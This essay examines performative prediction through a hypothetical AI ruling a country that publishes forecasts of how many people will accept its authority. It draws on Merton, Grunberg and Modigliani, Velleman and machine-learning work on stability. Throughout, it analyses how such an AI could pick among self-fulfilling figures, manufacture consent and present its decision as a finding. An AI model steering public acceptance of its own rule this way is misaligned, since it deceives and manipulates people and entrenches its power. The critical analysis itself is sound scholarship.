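# Performative prediction when a ruling AI forecasts consent to its own authority

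## Forecasts that change what they forecast, and the case of a ruling AI

Some forecasts change the events they are about. Depositors who hear that a bank will fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Drivers who hear that a road is clear turn onto it and fill it. Social scientists have written about such forecasts since the 1920s. Since 2020, researchers in a branch of machine learning called performative prediction have studied models whose deployment changes the data they predict.

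The effect has political consequences when the forecaster also governs. Suppose an AI system rules a country and, early in its rule, forecasts that 70 percent of the population will accept its authority. It publishes the figure and plans around it, budgeting for little resistance, closing most of the offices that hear appeals against its decisions, and letting the old ministries deteriorate. Two years later, a survey finds that 70 percent do accept its rule, and the AI cites the result as proof that its forecast was right.

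### Hearing a forecast and acting on one

The forecast could have influenced the survey both through the people who heard it and through the ruler, who acted on it. A teacher who dislikes the new government hears that seven in ten of her neighbours will go along with it, and she stops arguing. A farmer who never heard the figure finds that the appeals office in his district has closed and that the only working land registry belongs to the AI, so he registers his land there. The survey counts both of them as accepting.

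Predictive models already affect people who never see the prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which can cause the default. In one of the paper's medical examples, a model gives a patient a high chance of dying, the doctors switch from life-saving treatment to supportive care, and the patient dies. Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. When a model rates a discharged patient as likely to return to hospital, the staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

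In practice the two routes often mix. In *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, the philosopher Matthew Kopec (2011) points out that people can express a prediction by building an institution around it. In his example, when a school puts a new pupil in a reading group for poor performers, anyone who knows the group's purpose learns what the school expects of the child. A closed appeals office could similarly reveal the AI's forecast to people who never read its announcement.

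A public forecast can change the outcome because people learn of it or someone acts on it. With a private forecast, neither happens. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew this distinction in 1954, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes private predictions as having no causal power over events. Secrecy is therefore not enough to make a forecast private. If the AI kept its forecast secret but closed the appeals offices because of it, the forecast would still be public in this sense. Some philosophers have instead called a prediction private if the people concerned do not know about it. That definition works for an economist with no power over the market, but poorly for a ruler, who can act on a forecast without announcing it.

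### Coming true and being self-fulfilling

A forecast is self-fulfilling if it comes true because someone made it and would not have come true otherwise. It is self-defeating if it fails because someone made it. An almanac's correct forecast of tomorrow's sunrise is not self-fulfilling, because the sun would rise without it. Likewise, if 70 percent of the country would have accepted the AI's rule without a forecast, the AI's forecast of 70 percent was accurate but not self-fulfilling.

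Kopec insists on this condition because a cause can be sufficient for an event without making any difference to it. The announcement might have been enough to win over a man who was going to accept anyway. He also argues that a strict version of the condition excludes nearly everything in social science, where chance always plays some part. In his example, voters who have made up their minds favour Smith over Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters will each flip a coin. Jones can win only if all ten coins fall his way, a chance of about one in a thousand. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not meant to vote turn out for him. Smith now needs all ten coins, so the broadcast has made Jones's victory almost certain but has not guaranteed it. Kopec calls a prediction weakly self-fulfilling when spreading it raises the probability of the event.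 He calls it strongly self-fulfilling only when spreading it is sufficient to switch the prediction from false to true.

Even with that repair, labeling a forecast as self-fulfilling or not can mislead. Suppose that 55 percent of people would have accepted the AI's rule with no forecast, and that 70 percent accept it after one. A forecast that "most people" would accept is not self-fulfilling, because it would have been true anyway. A forecast of 70 percent is self-fulfilling, because acceptance would otherwise have been 55 percent. The label depends on the forecast's wording, even though acceptance rises by 15 points in both cases. A more useful quantity is baseline acceptance, the share of people who would have accepted had the AI neither published the forecast nor acted on it.

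Baseline acceptance may not always be a well-defined number. The sociologist Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, illustrates the general difficulty with the case of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. It is unclear whether the crowd was "really" peaceful beforehand, so Biggs asks what it would have done had the police shown restraint. We can likewise ask what people with no prior opinion about rule by an AI would have come to think if the AI had not told them what their opinion would be. The answer may depend on what they would have heard instead.

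### From Morgenstern to Buck

The economist Oskar Morgenstern made the first sustained argument of this sort in 1928. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount it, he held that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome and so made the forecast invalid. His conclusion was too strong. Grunberg, Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a published forecast can be correct if it allows for the reaction to it. But being correct after publication is a weaker achievement than it sounds, for reasons the sociologist Robert Merton had explained several years earlier.

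Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors queue for their savings, the queue alarms more depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of the situation that evokes behaviour which makes it come true. He added that "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right from the start. The AI uses its survey in the same way, as proof that its forecast of consent was right.

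A bank run happens because people hear the prophecy and act on it, but in Merton's main subject, American racism, the believers' own actions made the prediction come true. White union members believed that Black workers were strikebreakers by disposition and shut them out of the unions. Since most other jobs were also closed to them, many Black workers took the jobs that struck employers offered. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions admitted Black workers. This before-and-after comparison is not controlled, but it is the right kind of evidence because it shows what people do when others stop acting on the prediction.

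Merton also said that whites denied Black Americans a decent education because they believed them to be intellectually inferior. Biggs suspects that this belief was more of a rationalization for hatred and fear, in which case changing it would not have given Black Americans a decent education. A ruling AI, like any other ruler, might similarly close the appeals offices whatever it forecast. It would still have produced the acceptance that followed, but its forecast would have played no part.

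Kopec gives Merton's remark about the prophet a formal basis. Let *H* be the theory behind a forecast, *O* the predicted outcome and *D* the event of spreading the forecast. On a standard account of evidence, *O* supports *H* to the extent that *O* is more probable if *H* is true than if *H* is false. When the forecast is strongly self-fulfilling, *D* guarantees *O* in either case, so

Pr(*O* | *H* and *D*) / Pr(*O* | not-*H* and *D*) = 1/1 = 1,

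and the outcome is no evidence at all for the theory. Weaker effects are harder to read. Kopec works through three small elections in which a candidate's win would favour the analyst's hypothesis by a ratio of 3 if the analyst kept quiet. Announcing the prediction changes the ratio to 2 in one election, to 4 in another and to 3/4 in the remaining one, where the predicted win counts slightly against the hypothesis. The AI's survey result could thus be worthless as evidence, or fairly good evidence, depending on how people respond to the forecast.

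The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalls introducing the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a theory, expectation or prediction on the event it describes, since the oracle's prediction led Oedipus to kill his father. Merton thought the effect occurred only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. Popper thought for a time that it separated the social from the natural sciences. *The self-fulfilling prophecy and the sciences of man* (2019) quotes a passage from his autobiography in which he gives up this view because expectations often help to bring about what is expected in biology too. The essay also points out that Oedipus fulfilled the prophecy without knowing what he was doing. By contrast, a daughter whose father warns her that football will make her fail an exam can study harder, or she can decide that she prefers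 football and knowingly fulfil his prediction. Some of the people who accept the AI's rule after its announcement may likewise make a knowing choice, while others may fulfil the forecast without realising it, as Oedipus did.

Philosophers of science took up the subject in the 1960s under the name "reflexive predictions". Roger Buck's standard example, from 1963, was an economist who forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and switch their land to other uses, and the glut never comes. According to Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, Buck set four conditions for a reflexive prediction:

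- It would have had a different truth-value had its publicity been different.
- Its actual publicity was necessary for people to hold the beliefs that moved them.
- People believed it and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it.
- Something about the publicity or its effects was abnormal, or at least unexpected by someone involved.

The last condition does not fit a ruling AI well, because the AI might fully foresee the effect of its announcement. Buck's wording would still cover the case as long as the effect surprised people when it was pointed out to them.

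Harel objects to Buck's comparison with a world in which the forecast stayed private, since no scientist can observe that world. He proposes to compare predictions that the same theory makes about the same variable at different times. If the earlier predictions were true and the later ones fail because people believed them and reacted, the theory has become self-defeating. This could work for wheat prices, which economists forecast every season, but not for a new ruler's first forecast of its own acceptance, because there are no earlier forecasts to compare it with. Harel is right that the counterfactual is hard to measure, but that does not seem a good reason to stop asking about it.

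### Where the word "performative" comes from

The word "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who applied it to utterances that do something instead of describing something. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples "I apologize" and "I promise", where saying the words performs the act. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie applied the idea to finance. MacKenzie and Bamford write in *Counterperformativity* that once traders and regulators start to use a mathematical model, it can affect the markets it purports to describe. When using a model makes the market less like the model, the effect is called counterperformativity. The word entered machine learning in 2020, when Juan Perdomo and colleagues named the field of performative prediction.

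Mäki complains in *Performativity* that the wider use of the term blurs the difference between constituting a fact and causing it. Saying "I promise" constitutes a promise, without anyone else having to do anything. A forecast that 70 percent will accept a government can at most cause their acceptance, through what people or officials do next, and it may fail to do so.

Authority is a harder case than the price of wheat, though. Allegra Laboratory's *Knowing Economies, Doing Economies* explains that the sociologist Barry Barnes, whose work inspired one of MacKenzie's concepts, counted authority, money and marriage among the institutions that validate themselves. On this view, a person is an authority partly because people treat them as one. If Barnes is right, a forecast that people will treat the AI as their ruler concerns something partly made up of their beliefs about one another.

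### Acceptance, acquiescence, endorsement and consent

Acceptance is a person's willingness to live under the AI's rule, as shown by a survey, a vote or conduct. A clerk who ticks "willing" on the AI's questionnaire counts as accepting that rule, whatever the reason, so the word covers several quite different attitudes.

Acquiescence is going along because the alternative is worse or has disappeared. The farmer at the land registry may acquiesce while thinking that the AI has no right to govern anyone. Endorsement is a favourable judgment of the rule itself, as when a nurse thinks that the AI allocates hospital beds more fairly than the ministry did and tells her colleagues so. Her judgment does not by itself place her under the AI's authority, since a visitor from abroad could hold the same opinion. Consent is acceptance that can justify authority over the person who gives it. A plausible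 example is a resident who knows the terms, could vote to restore the old government without suffering for it, and votes for the AI.

A survey that asks only whether people are willing to live under the AI will not distinguish between the clerk, the farmer, the nurse and the voter. It will also hide some of the forecast's effect, because people do not all react to a forecast in the same direction. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. In the earlier example, baseline acceptance is 55 percent and the survey finds 70. If the forecast put off 5 percent of the population who would otherwise have accepted, then 50 percent accept as they would have anyway, and the forecast won over 20 percent, not just the net 15.

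Whether those 20 percent help to justify the AI's rule is a moral question that a survey can't answer. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that acceptance does not count if it was produced by the coercive power it is supposed to justify. Assessing the AI's claim to have been right about its people therefore requires asking how much of their acceptance would have existed without the forecast, and whether the rest counts.

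## When a published forecast of acceptance comes true, and when several would

An AI that tries to publish an accurate forecast of its own acceptance runs into a regress. Suppose that 55 percent of people would accept its rule if it published nothing. If it announces 55 percent, some of the others are reassured that most people are willing, and 62 percent accept. If it announces 62 percent instead, still more people are reassured, and about 68 percent accept. Morgenstern thought that no authoritative economic forecast could escape this problem. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and Herbert Simon's paper on election forecasts from the same year proved that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always a figure that comes true when published.

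### The theorem and its proof

Let *p* be the published forecast, written as a share of the population between 0 and 1. The response function *R* gives the share who accept once the AI has published *p*. In the example above, *R*(0.55) = 0.62. A forecast is correct after publication if *R*(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a fixed point of *R*. In one dimension, the 1954 result is that a continuous *R* (one with no jumps) has at least one fixed point.

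To prove this, let *g*(*p*) = *R*(*p*) − *p*, the outcome minus the forecast. Since *R*(*p*) is a share of people, it lies between 0 and 1. So *g*(0) = *R*(0) is at least zero, and *g*(1) = *R*(1) − 1 is at most zero. Since *R* is continuous, so is *g*. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero at some point, so *g*(*p*) = 0 for some *p* from 0 to 1. At that point *R*(*p*) = *p*.

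Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a version that can be drawn. In a square, the forecast runs along the bottom and the outcome up the side, and a diagonal joins the lower left corner to the upper right. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal. Each point where it does marks a forecast that would come true. If the forecast consists of several numbers, such as one for each province, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Simon cited.

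Under the theorem, a forecaster who knows *R* can solve the equation *R*(*p*) = *p* before publishing and be right the first time, whether or not a series of corrections would have reached the same figure. Roger Buck instead took the theorem to describe trial and error, in which the forecaster publishes a figure, sees it fail, and corrects it until it comes true, provided that the corrections converge. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that this was an "admittedly tempting mistake".

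Palacio-Vera points out that knowing *R* requires knowing how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct public forecast may exist without any forecaster being able to find it. In his example, a forecaster knows that the outcome will be half of whatever figure she publishes. She announces 7/8 but privately expects 7/16, and the outcome is 7/16. If that rule held for every figure, the only correct public forecast would be zero. The theorem guarantees that some forecast would come true, but it may be one that nobody wants to make.

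### Where the theorem can fail

The proof requires acceptance to change continuously with the forecast. Suppose an opposition movement has pledged to start a boycott if the AI ever forecasts that more than half the country will accept it. If the AI forecasts 50 percent or less, there is no boycott and 60 percent accept. If it forecasts more than that, the boycott goes ahead and 30 percent accept. The AI therefore cannot publish a correct figure.

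Simon argued that responses to forecasts would normally be continuous. The philosopher Grant Reaber offers a possible reason in *Rational Feedback*. In his cases, a mind reader measures how strongly you believe something and then sets the chance that it happens. Real measurements of continuous quantities are inexact, so the mind reader can't respond differently to two strengths of belief that are close enough together, and the response can't jump. This defence seems weaker for a published number than for a state of mind, because anyone can see that 50.1 is more than 50, and a pledge or a constitutional clause can depend on the difference. Individual jumps will tend to average out into a smooth curve when millions of people respond separately, each with their own threshold, but they may not when one organisation responds on behalf of many people.

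Critics of the proof have also objected that shares of people are not continuous quantities. A country of ten million has exactly 10,000,001 possible levels of acceptance. An exactly correct forecast may therefore not exist. For example, none exists in a country whose only inhabitant accepts if and only if the AI forecasts that he won't. But in a large population, some forecast is nearly correct if raising the forecast by one person changes the outcome by only a small share of the population. Let *r*(*k*) be the number of people who accept after the AI forecasts that *k* will, and suppose that raising the forecast by one person never changes this number by more than *m*. If everyone accepts after a forecast that everyone will, that forecast is correct. Otherwise, take the largest *k* for which *r*(*k*) is at least *k*. Then *r*(*k* + 1) is at most *k*, so *r*(*k*) exceeds *k* by no more than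 *r*(*k*) − *r*(*k* + 1), which is at most *m*. The forecast *k* is therefore right to within *m* people. With *m* equal to 1,000 in the country of ten million, the error is at most a hundredth of a percentage point.

The theorem is conditional, but that is enough to refute Morgenstern's claim that publication *necessarily* invalidates a forecast. This answers the more philosophical objection that pure mathematics cannot establish facts about society, although only observation can show whether a real population responds without jumps. The proof is also not redundant, as some might argue, just because published election forecasts have come true, since people may have ignored those forecasts.

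*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) identifies a less obvious obstacle. In a model of market exchange under uncertainty, there may be no statistically correct public forecast, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. A political example shows how more data can hurt. Suppose that only the AI knows whether the country's reservoirs are low or full, and that each is equally likely. If people never find out, 50 percent accept its rule when the reservoirs are low, because their water bills go up, and 70 percent when they are full. If people learn that the reservoirs are low, some forgive the AI for the higher bills, and 60 percent accept. If they learn that the reservoirs are full, some decide that they can manage without the AI, and again 60 percent accept.

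If the AI forecasts 50 percent acceptance in dry years and 70 percent in wet ones, people can work out the state of the reservoirs from the forecast, and 60 percent accept in both. If it forecasts 60 percent every year, people learn nothing about the reservoirs, and acceptance is 50 or 70 percent. No rule is right every year. Continuity fails because even a tiny difference between the dry-year and wet-year forecasts reveals the state of the reservoirs. But a forecast that ignores the reservoir data is right on average.

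*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, a recent machine-learning paper, reaches the much more optimistic result that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. Its standard of accuracy must be looser than an exact match with a single published figure, since the boycott example shows that such a match is not always possible.

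### Three true forecasts for the same country

Proving that some forecast would come true leaves open whether others would too. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run and readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money. The same curve can serve as an invented response function for a country under a ruling AI, if *p* is read as the share of people who accept:

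*R*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The product on the right is zero when *p* is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, and at those values *R*(*p*) = *p*. So if the AI forecasts that 10 percent will accept its rule, 10 percent will, and a forecast of 60 or 90 percent would also come true. The people have the same opinions and the same dispositions to react in all three cases, which differ only in the forecast the AI publishes.

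The three forecasts are not equally robust, though. Near a fixed point, the slope of *R* determines whether a small forecast error shrinks or grows in the outcome. At 10 percent the slope is 0.4, so if the AI publishes a figure one point too high, the outcome is only about 0.4 points too high. At 90 percent the slope is 0.64, so the same error shrinks less, to about 0.64 points. At 60 percent the slope is 1.225, so the error grows to more than 1.2 points. Fixed points where errors shrink are called attracting, and those where errors grow are called repelling.

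The difference matters if the AI forecasts repeatedly. Suppose it publishes last year's survey result as this year's forecast, much as a company retrains a model on its latest data, and the response function stays the same. The table shows three countries that differ only in the first published forecast.

| Rounds completed | First forecast 55% | First forecast 60% | First forecast 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
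| 0 | 55.0% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 60.0% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 52.3% | 60.0% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 45.4% | 60.0% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 22.3% | 60.0% | 82.7% |
| 15 | 10.4% | 60.0% | 88.7% |

A ten-point difference in the first announcement grows to 78 points after fifteen rounds. Forecasts that start below 60 percent end up at 10 percent, and those that start above it end up at 90. The country in the middle column stays at 60 percent only because its forecast is exactly right. If a rounding error had put its first figure at 59 percent, acceptance would have been 52 percent and falling by the tenth survey. The example also shows why Grunberg and Modigliani were right to correct Buck. A forecast of 60 percent would be correct on the day of publication, even though a forecaster who starts at any other figure and keeps adjusting will never reach it.

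The people in the first and third countries would probably find it hard to believe how alike they are. Nine in ten people refuse the AI's rule in one country and accept it in the other. Each country's surveys agree closely with its forecasts, and neither country has any data from the range where the other's surveys and forecasts fall.

In practice, far more than three forecasts would look correct. On this curve, every forecast from 48 to 96 percent is within three points of the outcome, so a survey with a three-point margin of error could not show that any of them was wrong. If the AI published 70 percent, for example, 71.8 percent would accept. In the extreme case, everyone is one of Palacio-Vera's trackers, who follow the crowd. His model then has a continuum of equilibria, and the response function lies along the whole diagonal because any forecast that people fully believe comes true.

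### Reporting a figure and deciding on it

Suppose the AI knows this curve and publishes a forecast of 90 percent. The forecast comes true, but the AI knew that 10 percent or 60 percent would also have come true, because the number of people who accept its rule depends on the figure it publishes. Its evidence about the people therefore gave it no reason to choose 90 percent over the other two. Something else must have determined the choice, perhaps a wish to stay in power, a tie-breaking rule in its code, or the starting value of a numerical search. On this argument, the AI has decided what share of the country will accept its rule and has presented the decision as a finding.

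Reaber calls the general puzzle the fixed point selection problem. Reaber's example is a blogger who wants to forecast a candidate's vote share honestly and knows that several figures would come true if published. Reaber writes that a blogger who likes the candidate would naturally publish the highest figure, unless silence would help even more. A ruling AI that was scrupulously honest and wanted to be accepted would publish 90 percent for the same reason.

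Perhaps a rule of good reasoning could select the fixed point instead, so that the forecaster's wishes played no part. Reaber considers several rules for beliefs whose strength affects whether they are true. One is to adopt the fixed point nearest to one half, which in this country would be 60 percent. Another is to adopt the farthest, but here 10 and 90 percent are equally far from one half. A long record of reaching a particular fixed point would be a reason to expect it again, but a new ruler has no such record. Reaber is inclined to think that rationality offers no informative answer, but admits that the arguments for this are weak.

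A forecaster could also try to disturb people as little as possible by choosing the true forecast nearest to what would have happened anyway. If baseline acceptance were 55 percent, the AI could publish 60 percent on those grounds. This rule does use evidence about the people, and it seems a better reason for a choice than love of power. But it is still a reason to bring about one outcome rather than another, not evidence that this outcome was coming. The same goes for Oesterheld and colleagues' suggestion that an AI whose only task is to answer questions should pick good fixed points over bad ones. If the AI found that people would be happier at 90 percent, that would be a reason to make 90 percent come true, but the AI would have evidence that 90 percent *will* come true only once it had settled on publishing it. Favouring 60 percent also has a practical drawback, since it is the one true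 forecast that the slightest error will undo.

### Velleman on beliefs that make themselves true

The philosopher David Velleman's 1989 paper "Epistemic Freedom" describes this kind of latitude. A person has it when she could assert any of several statements that contradict one another and would be right whichever she chose (Fernandes 2016, *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*). Velleman used the idea to explain why people feel free when they make up their minds. In Fernandes's example, Tamsin is wondering whether to go to bed or stay up reading, and has some motivation to do each. According to Velleman, she also has a standing desire to know what she is doing, which inclines her to do whatever she expects to do. If she comes to believe that she will stay up, this added inclination makes her do so, and the same goes for going to bed. Velleman holds that such a belief, when she knows that it will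 make itself true, *is* her decision.

Tamsin's belief is about her own behaviour. Another of Velleman's examples, adapted from Elizabeth Anscombe, is closer to the AI's forecast because it involves predicting what someone else will do. A doctor predicts where a nurse will take a patient, and the nurse takes the patient there because the doctor has said so. Velleman argues that even if the doctor has conclusive evidence about where the patient will end up, including evidence about what he himself is about to say, he would also be right if he predicted somewhere else. His being right therefore doesn't show that he discovered the destination by studying nurses.

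The example also answers the objection that a computer program has no latitude because its output is fixed in advance. Holton's lecture notes *Free Will XV* describe Velleman's distinction between a future that is causally open, because the present state of the world does not necessitate it, and one that is epistemically open, because more than one description of it would be correct. A future can be epistemically open without being causally open. An engineer who had read the AI's code might know for certain that it will publish 90 percent. She would also know that 10 percent would have come true if the code had made the AI publish that instead. Her certainty comes from evidence about the forecaster, since the evidence about the people still doesn't single out a figure.

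Many philosophers reject Velleman's claim that we may form such beliefs as we please. Fernandes argues that he confuses being justified after forming a belief with being justified in forming it. In her example, a boy named Carlo has learned that he gets whatever he believes Santa will bring him, within reason. His mother finds out what he expects and buys it. If Carlo came to believe that he would get a toy bear, he would be right and would then have good evidence for his belief. Before that, he has no more reason to expect a bear than anything else, and picking one would be wishful thinking. This would still be so if he found out that his mother buys the presents.

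Reaber is more sympathetic to Velleman, and asks what value a rule forbidding such beliefs would serve. The belief will do well on truth, accuracy, reliability and calibration, so it can't be any of those. One possible answer is that wanting to end up with a true belief is different from wanting to believe what is true. Carlo satisfies the first wish by picking any toy he likes, but the second requires a fact for his belief to match, and there isn't one yet.

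Neither side of this dispute supports the AI's claim that it was merely reporting. If Velleman is right, a belief that its holder knows to be self-fulfilling can amount to a decision. If Fernandes is right, the AI had no justification for expecting 90 percent before it settled on publishing 90 percent, so its evidence cannot explain why it chose that number. Fernandes also objects that Velleman relies on an unexplained ability to believe things at will, but this objection has little bearing on the AI, because publishing a number is an ordinary action and the AI can publish 10 or 90 percent without first believing either.

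Part of Fernandes's criticism helps assess a defence the AI might offer, that it simply followed its data. In her example, Tamsin's partner tells Tamsin that she will go to bed. Tamsin trusts her partner and believes the prediction, and that belief is enough to make her go. She formed it from evidence in the usual way, but a different prediction would also have come true. Similarly, an AI that always publishes the latest survey result sincerely derives its figure of 90 percent from the data, but its earlier announcements brought the data to that level.

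Fernandes also describes a man, Raamy, who is so stubborn that he would swim across a river full of crocodiles if he believed he would. But he is so frightened of crocodiles that he cannot form that belief, so he does not feel free to swim. An AI with a built-in rule to publish the highest fixed point may likewise have no alternative. In that case it seems more accurate to say that its designers made the decision, or that it came out of training without anyone deliberately making it. The people of the country had no more say in it than before.

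*Prediction and Decision* (2026) disputes the view, often held by philosophers influenced by Kant, that predicting and deciding are separate standpoints that a person cannot honestly combine. It starts from happy cases in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. The doctor seems to combine the two without bad faith, since he informs the patient and directs the nurse in a single sentence. The argument's conclusion should therefore be that the AI's forecast is a decision as well as a report. The AI can truthfully say that 90 percent will accept, but not that it learned this from the people.

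In one of Reaber's cases, you are a captive in the same position as the AI. The king of Mars makes you his adviser on whether to execute prisoners. Each morning you read a prisoner's file, the king finds out how probable you think the execution is, and he has the prisoner executed with exactly that probability. Every belief you could hold is a fixed point, as every forecast would be in a country made up entirely of trackers. At first you might find it hard to make yourself expect what you want for the prisoner. After many days, Reaber suggests, you might come to think of yourself as deciding each prisoner's fate as you look at the file. Reaber leaves open whether you would be right to think so, but it would at least be strange to deny all responsibility because your predictions were well calibrated.

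### If only one forecast would come true

The argument so far applies only when there is more than one fixed point, and many response functions have only one. Oesterheld and colleagues note that Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees a single fixed point if any change in the forecast changes the outcome by at most a constant fraction, less than one, of that change. A population in which higher forecasts never raise acceptance also has only one, because a level or falling curve can cross the rising diagonal only once.

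Palacio-Vera reaches a related conclusion with his hermits, who go against the crowd. When hermits make up a significant part of the group and people only partly correct their expectations after each mistake, acceptance settles at a level that doesn't depend on what anyone forecast, and the correct forecast comes true even if people don't fully believe it. A forecaster would thus find it harder to move a country with many hermits from one level of acceptance to another. If everyone is a hermit and corrects all of last year's error, though, acceptance can swing back and forth forever.

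In such a country the AI doesn't choose among true forecasts. But the single true forecast can still be a long way from baseline acceptance. The regress at the beginning of this section, in which a forecast of 55 percent produced 62 and a forecast of 62 would have produced 68, fits the rule

*R*(*p*) = 0.18 + 0.8*p*.

Each extra point in the forecast adds only 0.8 points to the outcome, so there is only one fixed point, at 0.18/(1 − 0.8) = 0.9, and only a forecast of 90 percent would come true. Baseline acceptance is 55 percent. Publishing that figure raises acceptance by seven points, and the feedback multiplies this increase by 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, for a total of 35 points. An AI whose only aim is to publish a correct figure will therefore add 35 points to its own acceptance.

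A response function also applies only to a particular way of publishing. Palacio-Vera notes that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, the correct forecast changes with how much people believe the published one. Suppose the AI published its figure in a technical appendix with its uncertainties spelled out, and this halved the forecast's effect on acceptance. The response function would become *R*(*p*) = 0.365 + 0.4*p*, and the only correct forecast would be about 61 percent instead of 90. An AI that controls how it publishes can therefore choose between 61 and 90 percent, even though each way of publishing has only one correct figure.

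### Publishing every true forecast, or none

A forecaster with several true forecasts could avoid picking one by publishing them all. The AI could announce that 10, 60 or 90 percent will accept its rule, depending on which figure it publishes alone. This would be more candid, since it would show people how much depends on the announcement. But the response function describes how people react to a single figure, and they might react differently to a list, with, say, 72 percent accepting. The announcement would still be true, because it only described what would happen if each figure were published alone, but it would no longer forecast how many people will accept. People would also try to guess which of the three figures others would take seriously, and the order in which the AI listed them might be enough to decide the outcome.

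A parliament could instead tell the AI in advance which forecast to publish when several would come true, for example the one closest to the last survey taken before any announcement. The parliament would then be choosing among levels of acceptance in place of the AI, and people could argue about the instruction before it took effect.

The AI's remaining option is to publish nothing, as Reaber advises an honest forecaster to do when there is no fixed point to publish. This works best if nobody expects a forecast. If the AI has published one every January for five years, people will notice when it skips a year. Some will assume that the figure was embarrassing and stop going along with the AI, while others may think that it no longer cares what they want. Silence then affects acceptance just as a published figure does, and an AI that knows the size of the effect can stay silent in order to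 produce it. In the country where the only true forecast is 90 percent, acceptance will stay at the baseline of 55 percent only if the AI keeps quiet before anyone has come to expect a forecast and does not act on the figure it withheld.

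## Learning what people accept and steering what they accept

A new ruler would not know its country's response function, so it could not solve for a true forecast in advance. An AI in power could still publish each year's survey result as its next forecast, the equivalent of a company retraining its model. Suppose that 30 percent of people would accept its rule if it published nothing, and that each point in a published forecast adds half a point to acceptance:

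*R*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*.

Suppose that before the AI publishes any forecast, a survey finds that 30 percent of people accept its authority. The AI forecasts 30 percent, and the next survey finds 45 percent. It then forecasts 45 percent, and the next survey finds 52.5 percent. When it forecasts that, acceptance rises to 56.25 percent. Later surveys approach 60 percent, the only fixed point, where a forecast would match the survey that follows it. Acceptance nearly doubles even though each forecast matches the latest survey.

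The AI did not choose its 60 percent forecast from a list of forecasts that would come true if announced, and it may never have considered how its announcements would affect consent. Performative prediction is largely the study of this kind of retraining, in which a model is refitted to data that its earlier predictions influenced.

### From one national figure to a model of everyone

The 1954 theorem concerned a single published figure, whereas in 2020 Perdomo and colleagues considered a machine-learning model that makes a separate prediction for each person. Its predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. A simple model might have one parameter and predict that people in towns accept the AI's rule with probability 1/2 + θ and people in the countryside with probability 1/2 − θ.

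The distribution map, D(θ), gives the population that results from deploying the model with parameters θ, where "population" means the statistical distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes, such as where they live and whether they accept. A loss function scores each prediction. With squared loss, if acceptance counts as 1 and refusal as 0, a prediction of 0.7 has a loss of 0.09 for a person who accepts and 0.49 for one who refuses. The performative risk, PR(θ), is the model's average loss on D(θ).

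A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the population that the first model produced, so retraining on that population gives the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the population that it would itself produce.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal models can differ, and their example can be adapted to town and country. In this version, 65 percent of people in towns and 35 percent in the countryside would accept if the model made the same prediction for everyone (θ = 0), and the model's predictions push these rates apart, to 0.65 + 0.25θ and 0.35 − 0.25θ. The stable model has θ = 0.2 and correctly predicts 70 and 30 percent. The optimal model has θ = 0.3 and predicts 80 and 20 percent, but the actual rates are 72.5 and 27.5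 percent. Its average loss is still lower, at 0.205 against 0.210 for the stable model, because exaggerating the division between town and country widens it, which makes individuals easier to predict.

The gap is larger in the country where acceptance went from 30 to 60 percent. If the AI gives everyone the same probability *p* of accepting, its performative risk is

*R*(*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *R*(*p*))*p*² = 0.3 − 0.1*p*.

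Performative risk is lowest at *p* = 1. Forecasting that everyone will accept gives a risk of 0.20, even though only 80 percent then accept, while the correct forecast of 60 percent gives 0.24. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that a model can even have the highest possible performative risk while being calibrated on the population it produces.

The conflict disappears if the AI is scored only on the national figure, by the squared difference between its forecast and the survey result. Sixty percent then has an error of zero and is both stable and optimal. This helps explain why the 1954 papers could do without the distinction between stability and optimality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say the distinction arises because machine-learning models usually can't predict everyone perfectly, even when the predictions are kept private. They also note that a model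 can change people's characteristics as well as their outcomes. For example, some people might move house or change what they tell the AI because of how it classifies them.

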